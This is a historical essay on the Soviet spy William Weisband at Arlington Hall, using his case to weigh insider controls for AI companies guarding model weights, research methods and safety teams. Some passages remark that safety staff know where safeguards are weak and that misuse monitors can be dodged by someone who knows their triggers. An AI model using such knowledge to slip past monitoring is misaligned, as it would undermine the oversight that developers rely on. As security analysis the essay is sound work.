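# William Weisband and the insider threat to AI developers: what a 1940s codebreaking penetration shows about protecting model weights and safety teams

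## Codebreaking secrets, model weights and the insider problem

William Weisband (1908–1967) was a Soviet agent who worked from 1944 to 1950 at Arlington Hall, the U.S. Army's codebreaking headquarters in Virginia. During those years its codebreakers learned to read some of the Soviet Union's secret messages. In 1948 Moscow changed its ciphers, and the codebreakers lost much of that access. Companies that train advanced AI models now hold secrets that foreign governments would like to have, and they too have to trust the people they hire.

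On 20 December 1946 Meredith Gardner, a linguist at Arlington Hall, broke into a two-year-old Soviet intelligence telegram and found a list of the leading scientists on the American atomic bomb project. Gardner later recalled that Weisband had looked over his shoulder as he filled in the worksheet. The story comes from an internal history by the National Security Agency, the codebreaking agency that grew out of Arlington Hall (NSA, 1995). Weisband did not belong to the project, later named Venona, but *William Weisband* (Gonzalez, 2020) describes him as working close to the people who did.

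In 1946, someone outside the project could still stand at its desks, so Weisband had not exactly broken in. By NSA's account, he had access to all of Arlington Hall's Russian work until about the end of 1948, when managers began to wall off its parts from one another.

Gonzalez quotes a 1949 report in which the Soviet security service credited material from "Zhora", its codename for Weisband, with prompting defensive measures that caused "a significant decrease in the effectiveness" of American codebreaking. Whether he passed on what he saw on that worksheet is unknown. Weisband admitted nothing, and the FBI never found out what, if anything, he gave away, according to Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*. The evidence that he passed secrets to Moscow therefore comes mostly from the Soviet report.

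What would have stopped him? And would the same measures protect an AI company? An answer needs some vocabulary from both trades.

### What codebreakers and AI developers guard

Signals intelligence is intelligence gained by intercepting and reading other people's communications. Cryptanalysis is the part that breaks ciphers without the key.

The telegrams on Gardner's desk had two layers of protection. A Soviet clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook and wrote down the number that stood for it. The clerk then added a second number from a one-time pad, a booklet of random digits that only the sender and the receiver held. The receiver subtracted the pad's digits and looked up the resulting numbers in the codebook. Nobody can break such a message if each page of the pad is used only once, but the Soviet plant that made the pads issued some pages twice, as NSA's *Venona Story* explains.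 Johnson attributes this to the pressure of the German advance on Moscow in 1941.

An invented example shows why the duplicates mattered. Suppose the codebook number is 2731 and the pad number is 5604. The clerk adds them digit by digit, drops the carries, and sends 7335. A second clerk in another city, using a duplicate of the same page, turns 4102 into 9706. An analyst who subtracts the second telegram from the first, also digit by digit, gets 8639, the same result as 2731 minus 4102. The pad has cancelled out, and the analyst only has to solve the codebook. Gardner got many of his early breaks from two code numbers that meant "spell" and "end spell", which Soviet clerks put around foreign words missing from the book.

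Johnson estimates that each Venona translation took about a person-year. Success also depended heavily on how many duplicate pages were in use. The analysts could read 49 percent of the telegrams that Soviet intelligence in New York sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 1.8 percent of those from 1942. Venona dealt only with old telegrams. Other sections at Arlington Hall were working on current Soviet systems and had the most to lose if Moscow found out.

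An AI developer's most compact secret is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model. RAND, a US research organisation, warns that a thief could abuse the model almost without limit.

Insiders can also steal research knowledge, the know-how for building the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needs for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who steals those methods can skip years of that research.

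AI developers also have safety teams, which test models for danger, build safeguards and detect misuse. Their members tend to know where the safeguards are weak and what the company's monitors look for, so an adversary has reason to recruit one.

### Penetration agents and employees who turn

An insider is a person who uses legitimate access to an organisation against its interests. A penetration agent is an insider who was already working for the adversary when hired. Weisband was a penetration agent who was carrying messages for Soviet intelligence in New York by 1936, six years before the Army drafted him.

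Other insiders turn later. Joseph Petersen, an NSA analyst, had worked with Dutch codebreakers during the Second World War. When the official exchange ended, he decided on his own to keep supplying them with information.

The difference matters because a background check may uncover a penetration agent's past, though an intelligence service may have taught the agent how to hide it. An employee who has not yet turned passes the same check honestly, and only attention to staff after hiring might catch the change. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the two as different grades of threat. They group disgruntled employees with organised criminals, and discuss operatives planted by a state only when they reach defences against major intelligence agencies. They concede that planted operatives remain difficult to detect.

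People also leak by accident, at conferences or over drinks. The twenty specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted took this risk very seriously, and ranked human sources in general as the greatest threat to research knowledge. That ranking reflects expert judgement, not a count of actual thefts. An employee who leaks by accident is not an insider in the sense used here, although some of the same controls help.

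### Files, knowledge and detection methods

When someone copies a file, its owner can still use the original. The same was true of the classified papers that Petersen collected at home and passed to Dutch intelligence officers from time to time. NSA's own work went on as before, but the agency had lost exclusive possession of its secrets and did not notice for years. The papers were also physical evidence, and when the FBI searched Petersen's apartment in 1953, it found enough of them to prosecute. The AI counterpart is the weights file. After a theft, the company's copy works as well as before, and the thief has a working model at once. But a company can control where the file is stored. Keeping the weights on a few guarded servers and off everybody's laptop rules out thefts that depend on an employee having a local copy.

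Insiders can carry secrets out in their memory, and an agency cannot list what they took as it can list missing papers. In 1960 two young NSA analysts, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, failed to return from leave. They reappeared at a press conference in Moscow, where they described how the agency was organised and which allies' messages it read. Investigators found no evidence that they had taken any documents, so, as Johnson remarks, what the Soviets learned from them could only be a matter of speculation.

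AI research has many secrets this small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism, the idea behind today's language models. Participants in their workshop thought something so compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A thief would still need computers, data and skilled engineers to use the idea. But it could improve every model the thief trained afterwards, so for a well-equipped rival it may be worth more than one set of weights.

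A detection method is a way of spotting an adversary's activity that works best, or only, while the adversary does not know of it. Arlington Hall's reading of current Soviet ciphers was one example. Moscow could end it by learning that a given system was being read and then abandoning that system, without needing any documents or technical details. Detection methods are the only kind of secret that betrayal takes away from the owner. However, the loss affected only future messages. Moscow could not take back telegrams that the Americans had already collected, and NSA went on working through the Venona messages until 1980.

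AI companies can use detection methods to find their own leakers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' list of measures includes the "canary trap", a piece of deliberate misinformation. Usually, security staff plant a different false detail in each reader's copy of a document, so that they can trace a leaked copy to its source. An employee who knows about the trap can compare copies with a colleague and remove the details. A safety team's misuse monitors may have a similar weakness, depending on how easily a user who knows the triggers can avoid them.

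A training recipe exists as code, as a written guide and in the memory of the people who devised it, so guarding only the code means the recipe can still leak through the guide or those people. Weisband's case also involved both documents and knowledge. Any report he photographed was a file, and the information in it was enough to end a detection method.

### The seven controls

Organisations have seven main controls against insiders, all of which apply as well to an Army codebreaking service as to an AI company. The question for each case, from Arlington Hall to OpenAI, is which controls would have stopped the insider and which would only have reduced the harm.

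1. Vetting is the check on a person's background and loyalties, before hiring and at intervals afterwards. It can turn up a hidden past. It cannot see a future change of heart, and it misses things that are there to find: an Army background investigation in early 1950 produced nothing against Weisband, within months of the FBI's identifying him as a Soviet agent. The investigators had interviewed two of his friends.

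2. Compartments divide secrets so that each person sees only what their own work requires. They limit how much any one insider can betray, including a penetration agent whom vetting has missed, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make them the main defence for research knowledge. They do nothing about the secrets that a person's job does require. Compartments around Venona might have kept Weisband out, but Gardner would still have known everything. They also get in the way of research, which often advances when somebody combines ideas from different teams.

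3. Physical zones are rooms that only certain people may enter, often without phones or other devices. They block the glance over a shoulder, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count among the threats specific to research knowledge, and they make it harder to photograph a screen. They cannot stop a person who belongs in the room from talking about it outside. The study's specialists disagreed about the more elaborate versions, such as soundproofed and shielded rooms. Some of those with a background in ordinary computer security doubted that the rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against a hostile state.

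4. Two-person authorisation means that a sensitive action needs the approval of a second person. It suits actions that are rare and easy to define, such as copying a weights file, and it forces a lone insider to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. It has no hold on memory, since nobody needs approval to remember something. It also weakens when the second person approves requests out of habit.

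5. Limits on copying out are technical caps and checks on how much data can leave a protected system. Their value depends on size. A set of weights is a very large file, and a low enough cap can make stealing it slow and conspicuous. A method that fits into a few lines of text will pass under any cap that still lets people work.

6. Logging with review is a record of who opened, copied or moved what, together with somebody who reads it. It blocks nothing by itself. It can expose a slow theft before the end and show afterwards what is gone, provided that the reviewer knows what normal work looks like. Arlington Hall kept no close check on its documents, and NSA concluded that Weisband could easily have taken papers out at night, photographed them and returned them in the morning. A register of loans, with a reader, would have made that riskier. It would have shown nothing of what he saw at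 Gardner's desk.

7. Departure checks are the steps an organisation takes when somebody leaves: closing accounts, recovering devices and papers, looking back over recent copying, and reminding the person of their duties. They also cover the employee who leaves without saying so. Nobody at NSA asked where Martin and Mitchell were until they were a week overdue, and afterwards the agency required supervisors to report anyone three hours late for work. Such checks can catch files on the way out, or warn of a defection early enough for others to limit the damage. They cannot recover what the person has learned.

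## William Weisband at Arlington Hall, 1944 to 1950

By the time Weisband reported to Arlington Hall in October 1944, he had worked for Soviet intelligence for about ten years, and the Army did not know. When it found out, its codebreakers kept the affair as quiet as they could, so the story has come out slowly and in pieces. Benson (1995), the security officer who wrote NSA's internal history of Venona, found the records "discarded, missing, incomplete" and relied on the memories of people who had worked beside Weisband. Notes from Soviet archives later filled some of the gaps. Benson and John Schindler, an NSA analyst, used them for a 2003 symposium paper, which is now public as *LINK* in Schindler's newsletter, Top Secret Umbra. Link was one of Weisband's codenames. Raymond Batvinis, a retired FBI agent, had the most documents to work from for *Agent Link* (2024), with about 2,000 pages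 of FBI files and nearly 1,000 from NSA.

### Hotel clerk, courier, handler

Accounts differ on Weisband's birthplace. Batvinis, in chapter one of *Agent Link*, writes that his parents left Odessa around 1906 to escape anti-Jewish violence and settled in Alexandria, Egypt, where Weisband, their youngest son, was born on 28 August 1908. The family moved to New York in February 1925, after his father lied to the immigration authorities about who was sponsoring them. Benson and Schindler held that Weisband came from Russia and had deceived the Army about it, which they considered the most significant falsehood in his file. Gonzalez also favours Odessa. Peake (2024), in *Review of “Agent Link” in Studies in Intelligence*, attributes the confusion to Weisband's own claim, late in life, that he was born in Russia. Batvinis can name the schools Weisband attended in Alexandria. If Batvinis is right,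 Weisband told the truth about his birthplace on his Army forms, and no investigator could have caught him lying about it.

Prout (2024), in *SIGINT Secrecy*, dates Weisband's recruitment to about 1934, when he was a clerk at the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York. The Depression had cut his pay, and he was sneaking friends and relatives into empty rooms, presumably for a share of the savings. Gonzalez instead says Soviet intelligence recruited him in Moscow, where he probably attended the Lenin School, which taught foreign communists ideology and underground work. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Benson and Schindler take the 1934 date from Soviet files, but they also think he trained in the Soviet Union at some stage, because that would explain the gaps in his résumé. Nobody outside Russia knows how he was recruited, and Peake allows that the papers may be lost.

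Weisband's early work was as a courier. A former girlfriend told the FBI after 1950 that he used to deliver and collect packages on a fixed schedule, sometimes meeting strangers, and that the work paid well. He had told her that "they" would kill him if they learned he had confided in her. In November 1938 the New York police arrested him for harbouring an illegal immigrant, with whom he shared an apartment. Their landlady had called the police after the two men failed to pay the rent, although they seemed to have plenty of cash. The other man went free on grounds of insanity and vanished. The FBI later concluded that this man was a Soviet operative living under a false identity. The charge against Weisband seems to have lapsed, and he became an American citizen the same year.

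In 1941 he moved to Los Angeles and began to run an agent himself, Jones Orin York. York worked for the Northrop aircraft company (Gonzalez says Douglas) and had been selling documents to Soviet intelligence since the mid-1930s. His previous handler had torn a photograph of Shirley Temple in half and given him one piece. In August or September 1941, a man came to York's apartment in Hollywood with the other piece. He said his name was Bill and gave a surname that York remembered as something like "Vilesband".

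York wanted a camera, so at their next meeting Weisband gave him about $250. York bought one on Wilshire Boulevard on 15 October 1941 for $257, and the FBI later used the shop's record of the sale to date the first meeting. Over the next year the two men met in bars and nightclubs. York handed over film and summaries, including specifications for the P-61 night fighter, and Weisband paid him roughly $1,500. Weisband took notes in Arabic in the margins of newspapers. He complained that the Western allies were slow to open a second front in Europe while "our people" died by the thousands.

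### The Army's linguist

The Army drafted Weisband on 1 September 1942. He knew several languages and had some radio training, and the Army sent him to officer school and commissioned him in the Signal Corps, which ran its codebreaking. In the summer of 1943 he spent about a month at Arlington Hall, on a course that was probably in Italian, before going overseas. Arthur Levenson, an officer school classmate who had served at Arlington Hall as an enlisted man, was surprised that the Army would post someone with Weisband's foreign background there. Levenson, who later became a senior NSA executive, said in a 1980 interview that "they should have listened to me".

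Soviet intelligence kept track of Weisband too. In June 1943 its New York office told Moscow that an agent called Zveno, the Russian for "link", had just spent four weeks on an Italian course at a place in Virginia whose name ended in "-ington". He expected to reach Britain at the end of July, and on Sundays he would wait for a contact outside the Leicester Galleries in London. Weisband landed in Britain on about 29 July. In 1995 Benson called him only "possibly" Zveno, since another agency might have taught Italian in Arlington. By 2003 Benson and Schindler were sure he was Zveno. The telegram was one of the Venona messages. Analysts issued the best translation in 1979, twelve years after Weisband's death, and even then nobody recognised him.

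Weisband spent most of the following year with the Free French forces in North Africa and Italy, working on cipher security. His commanding officer thought him excellent. He also got to know Colonel Harold Hayes, who ran Army codebreaking in the Mediterranean and went home early in 1944 to take charge of operations at Arlington Hall. Frank Rowlett, a senior codebreaker there, needed a Russian linguist, and Hayes had Weisband transferred.

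Weisband arrived without the security check the Army normally required for signals intelligence work. Rowlett told Hayes that this was irregular, but let it go when Hayes vouched for Weisband. Benson points out that the Army had cleared Weisband for cipher duties in April 1943, so he had passed some check, though perhaps not a thorough one. But the Army's rule for codebreakers since 1939 had been to take citizens, "preferably native born", and in this case it accepted a colonel's word instead. Weisband may have started in the section that worked on Romance-language messages. He was in the Russian unit by about January 1945.

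His handlers regained contact with him within weeks. On 16 February 1945 Moscow telegraphed New York that, according to Soviet naval intelligence, Zveno would await a meeting at nine in the evening on the 24th. In 1995 Benson could not explain this, because Weisband had no known link to the Soviet navy. Later, a CIA official who had known Weisband recalled him saying that he had interpreted for a Soviet naval delegation in the Mediterranean. Benson and Schindler concluded that naval intelligence had found him there and passed him back to his old service. They also cite the memoirs of Aleksandr Feklisov, a Soviet officer in New York, who described meeting an American officer from Arlington Hall that month. Feklisov disguised the man's identity, so the match with Weisband is an inference, though the dates fit well.

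Weisband left the Army in May 1946 and stayed on at Arlington Hall as a civilian. According to Prout, nobody ran a new security check when he changed status.

### What he could see, and what he picked up

Descriptions of his job differ widely. Gonzalez calls him the lead Russian translator. Gene Grabeel, who helped found the Russian section, remembered him as a friendly "floorwalker" who did nothing. Organisation charts list him as assistant director of the Russian language staff in June 1946, and by September 1947 he also belonged to the unit working on Soviet military and air force messages. By June 1948 he was deputy head of a group that scanned plain text, meaning messages the Soviets had sent unenciphered. The group had about 55 people by the end of that year. Cecil Phillips, a codebreaker who worked with him and helped Benson with the history, may have given the best description. Phillips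 thought that for two or three years Weisband was the section's best Russian linguist in skill if not in rank, and that anyone with a language problem could call on him.

Much of what he learned therefore came with the job. He taught Russian classes in 1945 and 1946. He almost certainly translated Soviet military messages, and Phillips believed Weisband could see any report the section issued in multiple copies. In 1947 Ray VanHouten, who headed a group of cryptanalysts in the section, regularly briefed senior officials on which Soviet systems his people had broken and expected to break next. Weisband would come up afterwards, while the charts were still out, and ask how the analysts had solved the overlapping messages. VanHouten did not think Weisband caught on very quickly. By that September Weisband had joined the section VanHouten helped to run, so it is hard to call his questions improper.

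Peake writes that Weisband translated the Venona messages, but Benson and Schindler, like Gonzalez, place him outside the project. He still helped its analysts with their Russian and with training recruits. Phillips had proposed giving recruits an artificial exercise instead of real telegrams, and his colleagues made one by enciphering invented Soviet texts with the same stretch of key. Weisband helped the recruits solve it. He therefore knew how duplicate pads made it possible to read the messages, and he learned this with the approval of the people in charge.

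Meredith Gardner, however, recalled orders to withhold his results even from colleagues who were working to support him. Katurah McDonald, one of the first analysts on the Soviet diplomatic telegrams, later told him how disappointed she had been that nobody told her the central secret, that he was reading Soviet intelligence messages. Weisband learned it by looking over Gardner's shoulder. Benson and Schindler say he reported it to Moscow, but they rely on one man's recollection, a memoir by the Soviet intelligence officer Yuri Modin published almost fifty years later.

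He also made friends with the people who handled documents. Ruby Roland, secretary to the head of the Russian unit, typed nearly all its reports. Weisband spent a lot of time at her desk, read over her shoulder, and asked her to show him anything interesting. He gave a party for all the section chiefs and their secretaries, which was generous for someone of his rank.

Early in 1948 a new member of Rowlett's staff was preparing a monthly report, marked for Colonel Hayes's eyes only, on the state of every codebreaking programme. Weisband asked her for a copy. She said she could not give him one on her own authority, and he assured her that he had always seen it before. He had, because the colleague who usually wrote the report had been showing it to him, since he did not seem to have enough to do.

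Weisband took documents out of Arlington Hall as well as passing on gossip. Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied extracts from Weisband's file in the Soviet archives, and History News Network's *Historians' Muted Response to the Vassiliev Papers Is Surprising* quotes one in which his handlers record receiving "a large quantity of highly valuable" documentary material from him in a single year. He had done similar work in California, where, according to Prout, he photographed documents that his agents brought him so that they could return the originals before anyone missed them.

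### The signs that people missed

Batvinis thinks Weisband's way of life should have alarmed people long before he did serious damage. His colleagues saw that he drank heavily, gambled and went to New York every few weeks, and that after he married a fellow employee he took her there for weekends of good hotels, restaurants and Broadway shows. They saw him buy a new Buick in 1947 and drive it to Los Angeles, where he said he would sell it at a profit. Some of them noticed that he sometimes said "we" when he spoke about the Russians.

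Weisband had an explanation for most of this. His father had been a jeweller and his brother Mark sold diamonds, and after Mark died Weisband sold rings and watches at Arlington Hall out of a chamois bag, mostly for under $100. The jewellery business explained the trips and some of the cash, and an inheritance explained the rest. His job as a roving language adviser explained why he went from room to room. The people best placed to doubt him also liked him. Hayes drank with him at the officers' club. Maurice Klein, the best man at his wedding, was assistant to Rowlett, the director of operations, and later became NSA's director of personnel.

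An investigator who went beyond Weisband's friends could have found more. Prout says that the story of a legacy from his father was false and that a check would have exposed it. The 1938 arrest would have been in New York police files. But some of the worst facts were out of reach, because York was a spy himself and had reason to keep quiet, and a woman who believed that talking could get Weisband killed would not have told her story to an Army investigator making routine inquiries.

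The authorities had some suspicions about Weisband, but not enough for an espionage case. In 1948 the FBI learned that he had been in touch with a suspected Communist Party official in California. The FBI may not have known where he worked, and it did not tell Army intelligence until September 1949. At about that time, two people at Arlington Hall secretly reported doubts about his loyalty and suitability to a Colonel Forney, who had set up a programme there to monitor staff. Oliver Kirby, who headed the Russian work, told Benson that managers then restricted Weisband's access somewhat.

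The senior people at Arlington Hall had meanwhile suspected a spy for two years, since the Soviet systems started becoming unreadable in 1948. Carter Clarke, who took over the Army's codebreaking agency in January 1949, was one of them. Rowlett recalled in 1965 that an immediate inquiry had formally concluded that the Soviets' own security staff must have noticed the weakness in their ciphers on their own. Benson found no record of the Army or its successor agency looking for a leak, though he did locate a Navy study of October 1948 that found no clear evidence of one. In July 1948 Weisband, worried that the cipher changes might expose him, asked his handler to have Moscow make them more slowly, and he asked for asylum in the Soviet Union.

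In 1948, reviewers also recommended tighter security across the American codebreaking services, but feuds at the top of the intelligence agencies hindered the changes. A second review in 1952, two years after Weisband's exposure, found that "very little had been done".

### York's statement and a year in prison

Venona itself led the FBI to Weisband. Its telegrams from 1943 and 1944 mentioned an aircraft worker codenamed Needle and a courier called Nik. In 1949 the FBI identified Nik as Amadeo Sabatini, who had taken over handling Needle from Weisband. Sabatini named York, whom the FBI had already identified as Needle.

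FBI agents questioned York in Los Angeles on 10 April 1950, and he told them about Bill and the torn photograph. The same day, Weisband met his Soviet contact for the last time and collected almost $1,700 in cash. That month Moscow approved the asylum request he had made nearly two years earlier, but it was too late for him to use it.

On 12 April the FBI told Clarke. Weisband had moved to the new Armed Forces Security Agency, which had taken over most American codebreaking in 1949 and shared the site. Agents confronted him on 9 May. He denied spying, denied taking classified papers out of the building, and would not sign a sworn statement. He admitted that gambling had cost him $25,000 of his inheritance. The agency suspended him on 12 May along with his wife, Mabel, who by Benson's account knew nothing. York later picked him out of a crowd in Los Angeles.

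A federal grand jury there was investigating Soviet espionage on the West Coast. Weisband appeared before it once, in July or August (Benson's two accounts differ), and did not return when ordered to. A court convicted him of contempt that November, and he served a year in a federal prison camp in Washington State. He was never tried for anything else.

Thin evidence and the need for secrecy stood in the way of an espionage charge. The FBI had the word of York, a confessed spy, against that of Weisband, a former Army officer. York could describe the theft of aircraft plans, which had ended in 1942, but he knew nothing of Arlington Hall. To show what Weisband had done there, prosecutors would have had to reveal the codebreakers' work in court, which the government would not allow. The agency's director, Admiral Earl Stone, was nervous even about what Weisband might say to the grand jury. Kirby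 told Benson that the agency was just as happy for Weisband to keep his mouth shut and go quietly to jail.

The same secrecy kept the government from learning what it had lost. The FBI never interviewed Gardner, Phillips, Grabeel or the secretary whose typing Weisband used to read. The agents on the case did not know about Venona. Robert Lamphere, the FBI man who worked with Gardner on the telegrams, told Benson that he had no personal knowledge of the Weisband investigation. When NSA's director of security visited the CIA for a briefing in 1960, he still had not heard the detailed story that York had told ten years earlier. Benson thought the agency had papered over the case too quickly. That seems right, because a proper set of interviews in 1950 would have established what Weisband saw while people still remembered it well.

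The FBI questioned him again in 1953. He identified a photograph of York but refused to discuss him. Anatoli Golitsyn, a Soviet who defected in 1961, remembered an important agent in an American "ciphering or deciphering" service who had been jailed briefly around 1950 and had some connection with Alexandria. Benson thought this description fit Weisband almost suspiciously well, although Golitsyn seems to have given it before the Americans let him read any of their files. Weisband sold insurance in the Virginia suburbs until he died of a heart attack in May 1967. Batvinis reports that the KGB delivered $40,000 in cash to his widow a week later.

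### The seven controls against Weisband

Dividing the work into compartments would have made the most difference to Venona. McDonald obeyed an existing order to keep Gardner's results from other people, but nobody had applied it to a colleague who walked up. Restrictions on access to the project at the end of 1946 would also have had to cover the training exercise, because a person can give away the idea of duplicate pads without seeing a real telegram. By the time managers divided up the Russian work at the end of 1948, Weisband had been moving freely through it for almost four years.

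Physical zones fit the case even better. A locked room with an access list would have kept Weisband away from Gardner's worksheet and out of the chair beside the typist. It would have cost little and would not have required anyone to suspect him. But Gardner would have had to do without a fluent Russian speaker's help, or find one whom the Army had checked properly.

Arlington Hall had no formal rule requiring two people to authorise access to its reports, but one employee acted as if it did when she refused to give Weisband Hayes's monthly summary. Her refusal shows that the control could have worked, though it could also fail, since a colleague had been giving him the same report out of kindness. Any such rule would have had to bind the person who wrote the report as well as the person who asked for it.

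Logging and limits on copying apply only to documents. Records of document loans and searches at the gate would have made it riskier for Weisband to deliver papers in the quantity Moscow received, but he could still have told his handler which systems the Americans were reading.

Departure checks could have done almost nothing to stop Weisband, because he did not leave until the agency suspended him, a month after his last known meeting with a Soviet officer. His move from the Army to the civilian staff in 1946 was formally a departure and a chance to look at him again, but it called for the check the Army had skipped in 1944 rather than a departure check.

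Vetting is the only one of the seven that could have stopped him from reporting on his own work. The others would not have kept him from the Soviet military messages he translated, or from the plain-text group where he was second in command, because those were his job. The Army had natural occasions for a full check in 1943, 1944 and 1946, but as far as the available evidence shows, it made at most a limited one. A good investigator might have found the 1938 arrest and the missing inheritance. Either could have been reason enough to assign a lieutenant with a foreign background elsewhere, even though neither would have proved espionage.

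It is less certain that a check would have been done well. The investigators who cleared him in early 1950 had more information than anyone had in 1944. Army intelligence had held the FBI's letter about his Communist contact for months, and two of his colleagues had come forward. The investigators interviewed his friends and also Rowlett, who knew that Weisband had arrived without the usual check.

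## What Moscow changed in 1948, and how much was Weisband's doing

In 1948 American codebreakers were working on two sets of Soviet messages. The Venona analysts at Arlington Hall studied stored telegrams, mostly from the war, which Soviet clerks had enciphered with reused pad pages. A much larger joint project with the British, begun in 1945 and codenamed BOURBON, read current messages from the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. Weisband knew about both efforts and probably told Moscow about them. The Venona analysts went on identifying Soviet spies for years after the warning, but the BOURBON analysts lost the most valuable current traffic within months.

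### Solving telegrams that shared a pad page

When two telegrams used the same pad page, subtracting one from the other left the difference between two unknown code numbers, and the analyst had to guess one of them. The best guesses were numbers that clerks used often. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk for Soviet military intelligence who defected in Ottawa in September 1945, explained that 7810 in his codebook meant "begin spelling".

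Suppose a New York telegram has the group 2414 where a Washington telegram, enciphered with the same page, has 9706. Subtracting digit by digit, without borrowing, gives 3718. If the New York clerk was about to spell out a foreign name, his code number was 7810, so the Washington clerk's must have been 7810 minus 3718, or 4102. The guess is probably right if 4102 keeps turning up in other telegrams, in places where the same meaning would fit each time. The guess also gives the pad digits, 5604. If a clerk has used the page only once, the analyst can't check a guess this way, because some pad number would turn 2414 into any code number at all.

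Soviet intelligence encoded its telegrams of 1944 and 1945 with a one-part codebook, in which the code numbers followed the alphabetical order of the words. A number between those of two known words therefore stood for something between them in the dictionary. Benson gives this as one reason those telegrams were the easiest to exploit. The two-part codebook used in 1942 and 1943 lacked that order, and analysts did not break into it until December 1953.

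Frank Rowlett, who had accepted Weisband without the usual security check the year before, spent several days questioning Gouzenko outside Ottawa. He learned that each pad page held 250 digits, how a clerk prepared a message, and who made the pads. Gouzenko had also brought out the plain text of some enciphered telegrams. Arlington Hall still could not read the traffic, because it did not have the pads.

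Weisband's information was far easier to use, because Moscow only had to know which systems to replace. So the monthly status report that a colleague used to show him was probably more dangerous than any single translation.

### What the warning cost Venona

The Soviet pad factory produced about 35,000 duplicate pages in 1942, and clerks had used nearly all of them by the end of 1945. Moscow therefore had almost no duplicates left to withdraw when Weisband looked over Gardner's shoulder in December 1946. A few were still in use, and in 1949 British analysts were working on telegrams between Moscow and Canberra, some from as late as 1948, that had been enciphered with the same pages as wartime telegrams. A warning could have led Moscow to withdraw these remaining duplicates.

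Moscow could do nothing about the telegrams already in American files. Oliver Kirby, who headed the Russian work, dated the main results in notes from the end of 1949. Investigators identified Gregory Silvermaster, who ran a group of Soviet agents inside the US government, in November 1948. They identified Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee, in February 1949 and the atomic physicist Klaus Fuchs that August. In June 1950 the FBI matched another covername to Julius Rosenberg. The telegrams behind these cases dated from 1944 and 1945. If Weisband did report what he had seen, Moscow knew about Venona before any of the four identifications.

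Much remained to be found. In June 1950 the FBI's Robert Lamphere drew up a list that contained 206 covernames nobody had matched to a person. It took analysts until 1956 to break into a September 1944 telegram in which Moscow warned its intelligence chief in San Francisco that he was under surveillance.

A warning could still make a translation less useful. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, arrived in Washington in October 1949 as liaison to the FBI and CIA, and regularly received Venona reports. When the analysts were close to identifying Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had given Moscow Foreign Office telegrams, Philby warned him. Maclean fled to the Soviet Union in 1951 with another agent, Guy Burgess. The codebreakers still had their evidence, but the British lost the chance to arrest and question Maclean.

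### BOURBON and the current traffic

American and British codebreakers agreed in August 1945 to pool their work on Soviet communications. Sir Edward Travis, head of the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, confirmed that cooperation would be "complete, though informal". The Americans had by then identified 35 Soviet systems, six of them diplomatic, and analysts were solving two of those six. By January 1946 the partners had arranged to exchange all their translations.

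In June 1946 the American authorities took the liaison on Soviet work out of its special security category. Benson understands this to mean that the Russian problem in general was no longer a separate compartment, although Venona, the work on old telegrams, soon became one. Weisband had become a civilian employee in May. For two and a half years after the June change, the work that depended most on Moscow not knowing about it had less internal protection than Venona.

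The covername BOURBON went out of official use in December 1947, according to NSA's *The Days of BOURBON*, and people began to speak of the "Russian problem" instead. By then, work on Soviet targets dominated American signals intelligence. *Beyond BOURBON*, a 1995 NSA article by Michael Peterson, reports that in 1948 a third of all American signals intelligence staff, two thirds of new recruits and two thirds of radio intercept positions were assigned to Soviet targets. The British had more listening stations and still intercepted most of the traffic.

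Through codebreaking, analysts were building a nearly complete picture of Soviet military strength. Hatch and Benson (2000), in *The SIGINT Background*, an NSA history of codebreaking in the Korean War, compare the results with the successes of the Second World War. Benson and Schindler call the programme a "second ULTRA", after the wartime reading of high-level German ciphers. It was so valuable partly because the United States had few other sources on the Soviet Union, with very little aerial photography and hardly any spies.

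Work on current traffic is much easier to disrupt than work on an archive. Analysts need a system to stay in use long enough for them to solve it and then use the solution. A new codebook or cipher machine can make months of work useless, with no guarantee that they will solve the replacement. They could still decipher the backlog, as Arlington Hall did late in 1948. But a message that gives the position of an army division is of little use a year later, whereas a 1944 telegram that identifies a spy is useful for as long as the spy is alive. The same warning therefore did much more damage to BOURBON than to Venona.

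### A loss that took months

In the best-known version, the loss happened in a single day. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2003), a short item on a military news site, dates it to 29 October 1948, "Black Friday", when the Soviet Union and its allies supposedly changed all their codes, ciphers and procedures. Some people within NSA told the story about diplomatic traffic and dated it to 20 December 1949, a Tuesday. Benson treats that version as a legend that circulated among people who had never worked on Venona.

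According to Hatch and Benson, the systems stopped being readable over several months, and none of the losses came at the end of a week. Benson and Schindler put the beginning in mid-1948 and count five top-secret systems, all of which eventually became unreadable. An American naval study of October 1948 examined a Soviet order from that August to send enciphered messages by landline as far as possible. Radio operators cannot intercept messages sent by wire, however weak the cipher. On 15 November Travis wrote to Colonel Hayes, then head of Army codebreaking, about the sudden disappearance of high-grade traffic.

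The name "Black Friday" also exaggerates how much intelligence the Americans lost. In December 1948 Herbert Conley, a supervisor at Arlington Hall, reported that they were intercepting more low-level military and air force messages than before. Information about Soviet flights over Europe could reach Washington within a few hours of a flight being scheduled. Analysts could still learn a good deal from who was sending messages to whom, even without reading the messages.

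The largest remaining source was plain text, which would partly replace the lost systems. Soviet ministries, factories and research institutes exchanged a growing volume of unenciphered telegrams, and in July 1948 a joint conference in London agreed to exploit them more fully. During that year the Army and Navy codebreaking services more than doubled their staff of Russian linguists. By June, Weisband was already deputy head of the group that scanned these messages.

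### The case for Weisband as the cause

The Soviet memorandum that credits Weisband survives in Vassiliev's notes. Benson and Schindler date it to 1948 and Gonzalez to 1949. Besides the defensive measures, his superiors reported a "considerable current reduction in the amount of deciphering" by the Americans.

The officers wrote that for one year he had supplied documents on the deciphering of Soviet messages and the analysis of unenciphered radio correspondence, which matches his posts of 1947 and 1948. The single year may also explain why Moscow waited more than three years to act, although Weisband was back in touch with Soviet intelligence by February 1945. He may have passed on little but conversation at first and begun to deliver documents only around 1947. Many of the current systems were also still unbroken in 1945.

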